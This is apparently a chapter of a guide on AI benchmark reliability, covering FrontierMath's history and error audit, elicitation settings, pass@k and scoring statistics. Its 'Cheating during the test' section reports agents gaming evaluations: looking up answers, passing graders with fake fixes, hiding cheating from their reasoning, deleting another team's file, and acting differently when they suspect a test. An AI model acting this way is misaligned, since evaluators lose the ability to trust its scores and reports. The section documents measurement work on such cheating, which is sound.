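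Language models can check benchmark items for errors. In 2024, the best model tested on finding errors in MMLU scored 41.9% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Newer systems do much better, though on different benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system that found 83.3% of the problems experts had identified in a set of 50 biology tasks, for under $15. In another benchmark, the system found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed.

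Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, audited 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in over a quarter of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. Experts and independent bug reports confirmed many of the faults. This is stronger evidence that the flags were right than the rise in performance, because removing any set of tasks that models tend to fail raises the average, whether or not the tasks are faulty.

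When models help correct the tests they are graded on, the corrections may favor them. Suppose models A and B each know the right answer to 80% of 1,000 items. The answer key is wrong on 100 items, and each model gives the same wrong answer as the key on 10 of those, so both score 73%. Reviewers then check only the items on which A disagrees with the key. They correct 90 answers but miss the 10 on which A made the same mistake as the key. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, A now scores 81.0% and B about 79.3%. If the reviewers also wrongly accept A's answer on a tenth of the items where the key was right and A was wrong, the gap grows to nearly five points.

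The usual reply is that people review each flag, which helps with the second problem, especially if they make up their own minds first. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers assessed each flagged task before looking at the AI's analysis, and they judged more tasks broken than the AI-assisted review did. But they saw only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so we can't tell from their review how many faults the filter missed in the other 445.

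Auditors can estimate that number by having people also check a random sample of unflagged items. They can also flag items using models from several developers, which makes it less likely that a wrong key stays uncorrected because one model missed it.

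## FrontierMath: a mathematics benchmark from its first problems to saturation

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, showed several of these faults within two years. In November 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of its problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all the problems, and by September 2026 the best model had solved all but one of the private problems in the hardest tier.

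### The first problems

When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark, leading models already scored over 90% on the earlier benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. More than 60 mathematicians helped create the new problems, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the research-level problems and thought that, without a real expert in the area, the best hope of solving them was someone like a graduate student in a related field, working with an AI model and algebra software.

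Every problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. The answer also had to be hard to guess. Reviewers looked for shortcuts, and the target was less than a 1% chance of getting the answer without doing the mathematics.

One of the public sample problems is to find a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. For example, the curve for the cubic p(x) = x³ − 3x splits into a line and an ellipse, because p(x) = p(y) can be rewritten as (x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 3) = 0. The curve always includes the line x = y, and for most polynomials of degree 19 the rest is a single piece. For the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 19, however, the rest splits into nine ellipses. Further conditions narrow the choice to one polynomial, and the solver submits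 its value at x = 19, which has 25 digits.

Nobody will guess a 25-digit answer by luck, but a solver who suspects that a Chebyshev polynomial is the right choice can calculate it without proving anything.

Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and difficulty. Epoch AI also had a random sample reviewed a second time and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. It then tested six models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could write and run Python code as they worked, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

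The set grew to 300 problems, which Epoch AI divides into three tiers ranging from undergraduate mathematics to problems suitable for an advanced graduate student (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*).

### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI commissioned those 300 problems and owns them, which the public didn't know at launch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could name it as the funder. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November launch and got it before OpenAI announced o3 in December. It then disclosed the funding, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement either. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI conceded that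 it should have been more open with them.

The details came out in January 2025, after criticism on the forum LessWrong. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and argued that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. One commenter told Epoch AI to get the promise in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI staff said the company had neither trained on the problems nor used them to guide the development of o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* argued that the secrecy didn't make the benchmark worse, but that such an important test should have been transparent from the start.

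Access to the problems can help a developer even if it keeps its promise not to train on them. If the developer can see which problems its model fails, it knows which areas of mathematics the model needs more training in.

Epoch AI responded by holding out part of the benchmark from OpenAI. For Tiers 1–3, it withheld the solutions to about 50 randomly chosen problems, but OpenAI still received the problem statements. For Tier 4, a harder set added in July 2025, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions and hasn't seen the other 20. These 20 are a better check than the 50 withheld solutions, because a company that has a problem statement can try to work out the answer itself.

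The table compares scores on the two groups of problems, using figures from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and tier | Problems and solutions known to OpenAI | Held-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

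If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should score higher in the first column. On Tier 4 they scored much lower there. On Tiers 1–3 they scored higher, which is consistent with memorisation, but a ten-point difference could easily be chance with only 53 held-out problems. This kind of comparison can also miss contamination, as it would have in the MuSR experiment.

A result from Anthropic, which has no access to the private problems, is better evidence. Its Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, ahead of every OpenAI model then tested, so a model can get a very high score without its developer having seen them.

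### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced o3 with a FrontierMath score of over 25%, when most rival models scored around 2%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model on 18 April 2025. News reports such as *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) presented the difference as a sign that OpenAI had oversold the model.

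The two tests differed in several ways, including the amount of computation. Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25 o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said the higher score came from aggressive test-time compute settings. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold.

The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. Both statements appear in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

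The third difference was the set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The larger set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 45 were still in the larger set and o3 solved none of the added problems, it would have scored about 16%.

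Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had published two scores for o3, and that the lower one was 10% or less. OpenAI had also published two scores for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch AI's test. Glazer had read the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, which was extremely long, and found that the model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

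The 10% score is therefore the better guide to what customers received in April 2025. The 25% score shows roughly what OpenAI could do four months earlier with a larger model and much more compute. Because of these differences, the two scores don't belong on the same trend line.

### Tier 4

Tier 4 consists of 50 research-level problems, two of them public. The problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, the model solved one of the 48 private problems, although network errors and timeouts affected eight of its attempts.

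| Model | Version of the benchmark | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Even the version 1 rows don't all come from the same procedure. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual software. In November 2025, it raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, and it reran only a selection of recent strong models. Older models may therefore look slightly worse than they would under the current budget.

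When Epoch AI showed the solutions to the mathematicians who had written the problems, their reactions were mixed. Jay Pantone found that solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the work. But when Joel Hass responded to a correct solution by posing a harder version of the problem, GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too.

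Critics had expected models to find shortcuts. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that a test with short, checkable answers makes models look better at mathematics than they are, because research mostly consists of proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* partly supports this view. FrontierMath clearly tests background knowledge and long calculations, but how well it tests creativity is less clear, since a solver who knows the literature has less to invent.

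Shortcuts don't always work, though. One author of an unsolved problem thought models kept failing because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed the proof in his own research, and thought that attempting it might reveal that the truth was more subtle.

### The audit

Errors in the benchmark began to surface in January 2026, when Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. One had a faulty grader, and the other had an incorrect problem statement. Fixing them raised the scores of five OpenAI models. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of a public problem, which several models had answered correctly as written.

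On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the flags, the total was higher. Version 2 came out on 12 June with 338 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the changes.

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share with errors |
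| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Bogaart and colleagues describe the errors as "small but critical". The only account of what they were comes from an unsourced commentary, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*. It lists lost minus signs, off-by-one errors, and mistakes made in turning correct solutions into checking code, and adds that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors. The list is plausible, because a mathematician who understands a problem perfectly can still make such a slip in a long calculation and get the wrong answer.

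The second reviews at launch had suggested an error rate of 5%, an eighth of the rate the audit found. One likely reason is that checking an answer properly means solving the problem again, which can take days. A reviewer who only reads the author's solution may well agree with its method and miss a sign error. A strong model can attempt every problem from scratch several times, which makes these errors much easier to find.

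Every model scored higher on version 2, but the rankings stayed similar. The commentary puts GPT-5.5 at about 72.5% on the revised Tier 4, compared with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old one. If an OpenAI model did help to correct the answers, the corrections could have favoured OpenAI's models, for the reasons given in the previous section, but not by enough to keep them in first place.

### Saturation

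On the day version 2 came out, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Tier 4 was meant to be much harder, but the best model no longer scored lower on it.

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. Two of the tier's 43 remaining problems are public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Fable 5.1, had solved 36. OpenAI called the tier saturated 14 months after its release.

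### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI had already started on a successor. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in January 2026 with 14 problems, contains only questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement gives contributors' estimates of how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving a problem. The estimates range from a few weeks to ten years, and many contributors warned that they might be worthless. Schmidt Sciences paid for the work. Epoch AI owns the benchmark outright and sells anyone access to the programs that check answers, though by September OpenAI was the only buyer.

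An unsolved problem has no answer key, so Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are far too many possible grids to search, but a program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

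For other problems, the solver must submit an algorithm, which the program tests on cases too large for a brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof. Some problems may have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI's rough guess in *About FrontierMath* is that this applies to between 10% and 40% of them.

The benchmark's results are a list of solved problems, each rated for importance from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", rather than a percentage score. Once someone solves a problem and publishes the solution, Epoch AI retires the problem because later models could look up the answer.

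The first problem solved by AI was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed several times to prove, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and planned to write up the solution for publication. In July, Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems and removed this one after deciding that it didn't meet the minimum standard of importance. It also dropped two problems because their checking programs might have rejected correct solutions.

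Two better-known problems were solved in August. An Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, crediting three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Another team found a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃, the only one of the 26 sporadic groups still without a known example. One member of that team said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI credited AI with a solution only if the core ideas had clearly come from AI, so it credited this one to humans.

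A month later, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI. In the changelog on its *FrontierMath* page for the open problems, it recommends counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer about whether AI solved a problem. The number of AI solutions can therefore rise because the labeling rule changed, even if no more problems have been solved.

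Most open questions in mathematics call for a proof, so a benchmark whose answers must be checkable mathematical objects leaves them out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires a formal proof in Lean of either the conjecture or its negation. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

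That score is low given that AI systems were solving famous open problems at the time, including one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. But companies that announce such results often don't disclose how many problems they tried or what it cost. Adamczewski and Bloom used a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, so both figures are known. The scores may still understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

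### Trends drawn from version 1

Scores on version 1 were too low, and the answer-key formula gives an upper limit on the shortfall. If a model never matched a faulty answer, its score on the sound problems was its published score divided by the share of problems that were sound (57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4). The table assumes that errors were as common in the private problems as in the whole set.

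| Model | Tier | Version 1 score | Highest possible score on sound problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, as released | 1–3 | 10% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1–3 | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 50% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 38% | 60% |

A chart that switches from version 1 to version 2 in June 2026 will therefore show a jump that comes partly from the corrections to the benchmark. On Tier 4, the record rose from 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) to 88% (Claude Fable 5), and up to 22 of those 50 points could come from the corrections. On Tiers 1–3, the corrections could account for the entire rise from 50% to 87%.

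The true effect is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its mathematics research, includes an October 2025 finding that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If models had never matched a faulty answer, they would together have solved practically every sound problem by then. That is doubtful, since Fable 5 still missed 13% of the corrected problems eight months later. More likely, models got credit on some of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected, perhaps because they guessed what the problem's author had meant.

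The same October analysis estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Much of the rest probably consisted of problems with a wrong answer or a wrong statement, rather than problems too hard for the models. Anyone who took a levelling-off around 60% or 70% as a sign of slowing progress would have mistaken these errors for a limit on what the models could do.

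Comparisons between models on version 1 are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the errors lowered all scores by roughly the same factor. A model that scored twice as high as another probably also did about twice as well on the problems without errors. The errors also don't explain the difference between o3's two scores, because OpenAI and Epoch AI both used problems from before the audit.

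Errors in the problems also cannot explain the low scores at launch. A model that solved 2% of the problems in November 2024 could have solved at most about 4% of the error-free ones, even if errors were already as common then. By early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50% on Tiers 1–3, which still contained the errors.

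## Running a benchmark and reading the score

A model's benchmark score depends on how the test is run, even when the answer key is perfect. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 25% in OpenAI's test and 10% in Epoch AI's, partly because they ran it differently. The tester chooses the prompt, token budget, tools and much else. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through these choices.

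### Prompt, reasoning effort and token budget

GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of the science test GPQA, is about as simple to run as a benchmark can be. Each item is a question with four options. Yet when Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it, no two used the same wording, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.)

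Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. For a modern reasoning model on a simple test, prompt wording probably matters little. Older models could fail just because of how they formatted their answers. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format.

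Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. The token budget is a hard limit on the total number of tokens it can use. On the first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI eventually allowed a million tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message, and one that runs out without answering gets no credit.

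An evaluator can check whether a token limit is too low by plotting the score against tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. If the curve is still climbing at the limit, more tokens might help. METR saw signs of this when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 with 8 million tokens per task, so it raised the limit to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

### Tools and scaffold

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

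METR (2026) found much less difference when it compared its own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

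METR estimated time horizons on many random resamples of its data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better but isn't statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex may have done no better because they are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

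The two findings are compatible. Epoch AI's figures are the largest gaps it saw, so they may reflect some weak scaffolds, while METR compared four scaffolds that work reasonably well. Time horizon estimates also have wide error margins, so METR could have missed a moderate difference.

Evaluators can compare models by giving them all the same scaffold. To find out the most a model can do, they need a scaffold that suits it, but adjusting the scaffold until the score goes up risks fitting it to the test. METR therefore adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set.

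### Providers and failed runs

The same open-weight model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found such differences for every open model it tried on GPQA Diamond. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests when too many arrived at once. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass the effort setting correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss scored the same there at low, medium and high effort.

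Such bugs affected newly released models most, which is a problem because evaluators want to test these models immediately. The programming interface also affects scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which the model interacts with a simulated user.

The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs that never finish. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath's Tier 4, runs on three of the 48 problems still failed after at least ten retries, so Epoch marked those problems wrong. The model solved nine others, for a score of 19%. Leaving out the three problems would have raised the score to 20%. If the runs had finished and the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

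Leaving items out can also skew the score, because the missing ones may be unusually hard or easy. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to 67% to 71% on the full set.

### One attempt or several

A model's pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and its pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, then

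pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over all items.

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on version 1 of Tier 4. The model solved six of the 48 problems each time, so its estimated pass@1 is 12.5%. Across both runs it solved eight different problems, for a pass@2 of 17%. It must therefore have solved four problems, or 8% of the set, both times.

If every problem had been equally hard for it, with a 12.5% chance of success, two runs would have solved about 11 problems between them and had at most one or two in common. GPT-5 Pro evidently had a good chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. This is why nobody can work out a benchmark's pass@k from its average score alone. (The two runs weren't quite alike, since Epoch AI did one by hand in the web app and the other with its usual scaffold.)

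With n runs, c of them correct, the usual estimate for an item is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 runs, its pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

Confusing pass@10 with a single-run score can hide a large difference. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort setting solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share in a single run.

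A high pass@k is useful to a customer who can tell which attempt is right, for example by running a program's tests. Otherwise the model has to choose one answer. Some developers have it make many attempts and submit the most common answer, which counts as one attempt but uses far more compute.

### How much of a score is luck

Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4, or 88%. If those problems are a random sample of all the problems that could have been in the test, the standard error of the score is

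√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.878 × 0.122 / 41) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percentage points. A rival that solved 34 would score 83%, with a standard error of 5.9 points. The gap between them is 4.9 points, and its standard error is √(5.1² + 5.9²) ≈ 7.8 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much more than half the time.

The standard error formula is unreliable for scores close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, would run from 93% to 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that can't go above 100%, runs from 87% to 99.6%.

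Repeating a test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are in the test. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-5, which scored 84.5%, a single run would have a standard error of 2.6 points, while the published score has a standard error of 2.2. The error bars on Epoch AI's charts extend one standard error on each side of the score, so the true value should lie outside them about a third of the time.

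### Comparing models item by item

When two models take the same test, an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores. The calculation for 36 and 34 correct answers does not account for this, because it treats the scores as coming from separate samples of questions. A paired comparison uses only the questions that exactly one model answered correctly. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that answered such a question correctly.

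The last column of the table gives the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, between two equally good models.

| Scores out of 41 | Solved only by the first model | Solved only by the second | Probability by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 and 34 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 and 34 | 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 36 and 29 | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 36 and 29 | 11 | 4 | 12% |
| 40 and 36 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |

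If two models' totals are 36 and 29, comparing the totals alone gives a borderline p-value of about 5%. A paired comparison can make the evidence much stronger or weaker, depending on how much the models' successes overlap.

The last row has the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did, four extra problems wouldn't be enough to show with confidence that it is better. It would need six to get the probability below the customary 5%.

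Readers can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes a result for each item. If the test is private, the evaluator can identify the items by number without releasing the questions.

### Developers' scores and independent ones

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own results.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
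| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant. But Epoch AI's test could miss a small bias, because its standard errors mostly reflect the choice of questions, and both sides used the same ones. Leaving out Mistral's figure, which came from a third party, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. Some of that difference may be real, but it is too small to matter for most purposes.

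Some gaps between evaluators' scores for the same model are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't tell which ones differed, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

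On tests of agents, the scaffold is the most likely cause of a large gap between a developer's score and an independent one. For open-weight models, the cause is often the provider. On very hard problems, the amount of compute used at test time can matter most, and it was one of the main suspected causes of the gap for o3. Developers have an incentive to choose favourable settings, and they know their own models best. An independent score can also be too low if the evaluator used an unsuitable interface or didn't notice that answers were being cut off.

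### Cheating during the test

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules. According to CAISI, models mainly do this by finding the answer somewhere they weren't supposed to look or by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. Among 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two in which o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, and five in which o4-mini passed the tests with a change that wouldn't have worked as a real fix. Those five added one percentage point to o4-mini's score. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

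Evaluators look for cheating in the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also combines an automated monitor with manual review. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models didn't consistently try more or less often.

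Asking a model about cheating is not a reliable way to detect it. When AISI did so, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Since monitors also miss some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

Once evaluators find cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried three ways of scoring it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct.

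| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting the runs as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

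Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures cheating directly. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. The rates below come from the tracker and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
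| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. The rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, and counts, for example, an agent that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use.

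### What a published score should state

For others to compare a score with their own, the evaluator should report:

- the exact model, its reasoning effort, and the provider and interface
- the version of the benchmark and which items the model attempted
- the prompt, temperature, tools, scaffold and token budget
- the number of attempts per item and whether the score is an average, a best result or a vote
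- how many runs failed for technical reasons and how they affected the score
- how the evaluator looked for cheating and scored the runs in which it found any
- the standard error and, if possible, the result on each item

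## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can measure both the models of 2023 and today's. Most models also have no score on most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is under a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs, to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating.

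### Linking models that never took the same test

The scores below come from an early version of the ECI. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME competition. A dash means the data set has no score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
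| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4 took one with each. It easily beat Mistral 7B on grade-school problems and failed nearly all the competition problems, most of which GPT-5 solved. GPT-5 must therefore be well ahead of Mistral 7B. Working out how far ahead takes a formula that turns scores into distances:

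expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The item response theory curve from the section on benchmark design can also describe a whole benchmark instead of a single question. Solving it for the distance between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D gives C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is the model's score and α is the benchmark's slope.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model Y scores 90% on the easy test, which puts it ln 9 / 0.1 = 22 points above that difficulty. Y scores 20% on the hard test, which puts it 14 points below that test's difficulty, so the two difficulties are 36 points apart. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 60%, which puts it 4 points above that test's difficulty. Z is therefore 40 points more capable than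 X, and the formula predicts that X would score about 3% on the hard test.

That result depends heavily on Y. If Y had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the gap between X and Z would be 47 points. Scores near 0% or 100%, such as GPT-4's 92% and 1%, link benchmarks only weakly. The ECI estimates all the values together from many models and benchmarks so that no single link affects the result too much.

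### What the slope does

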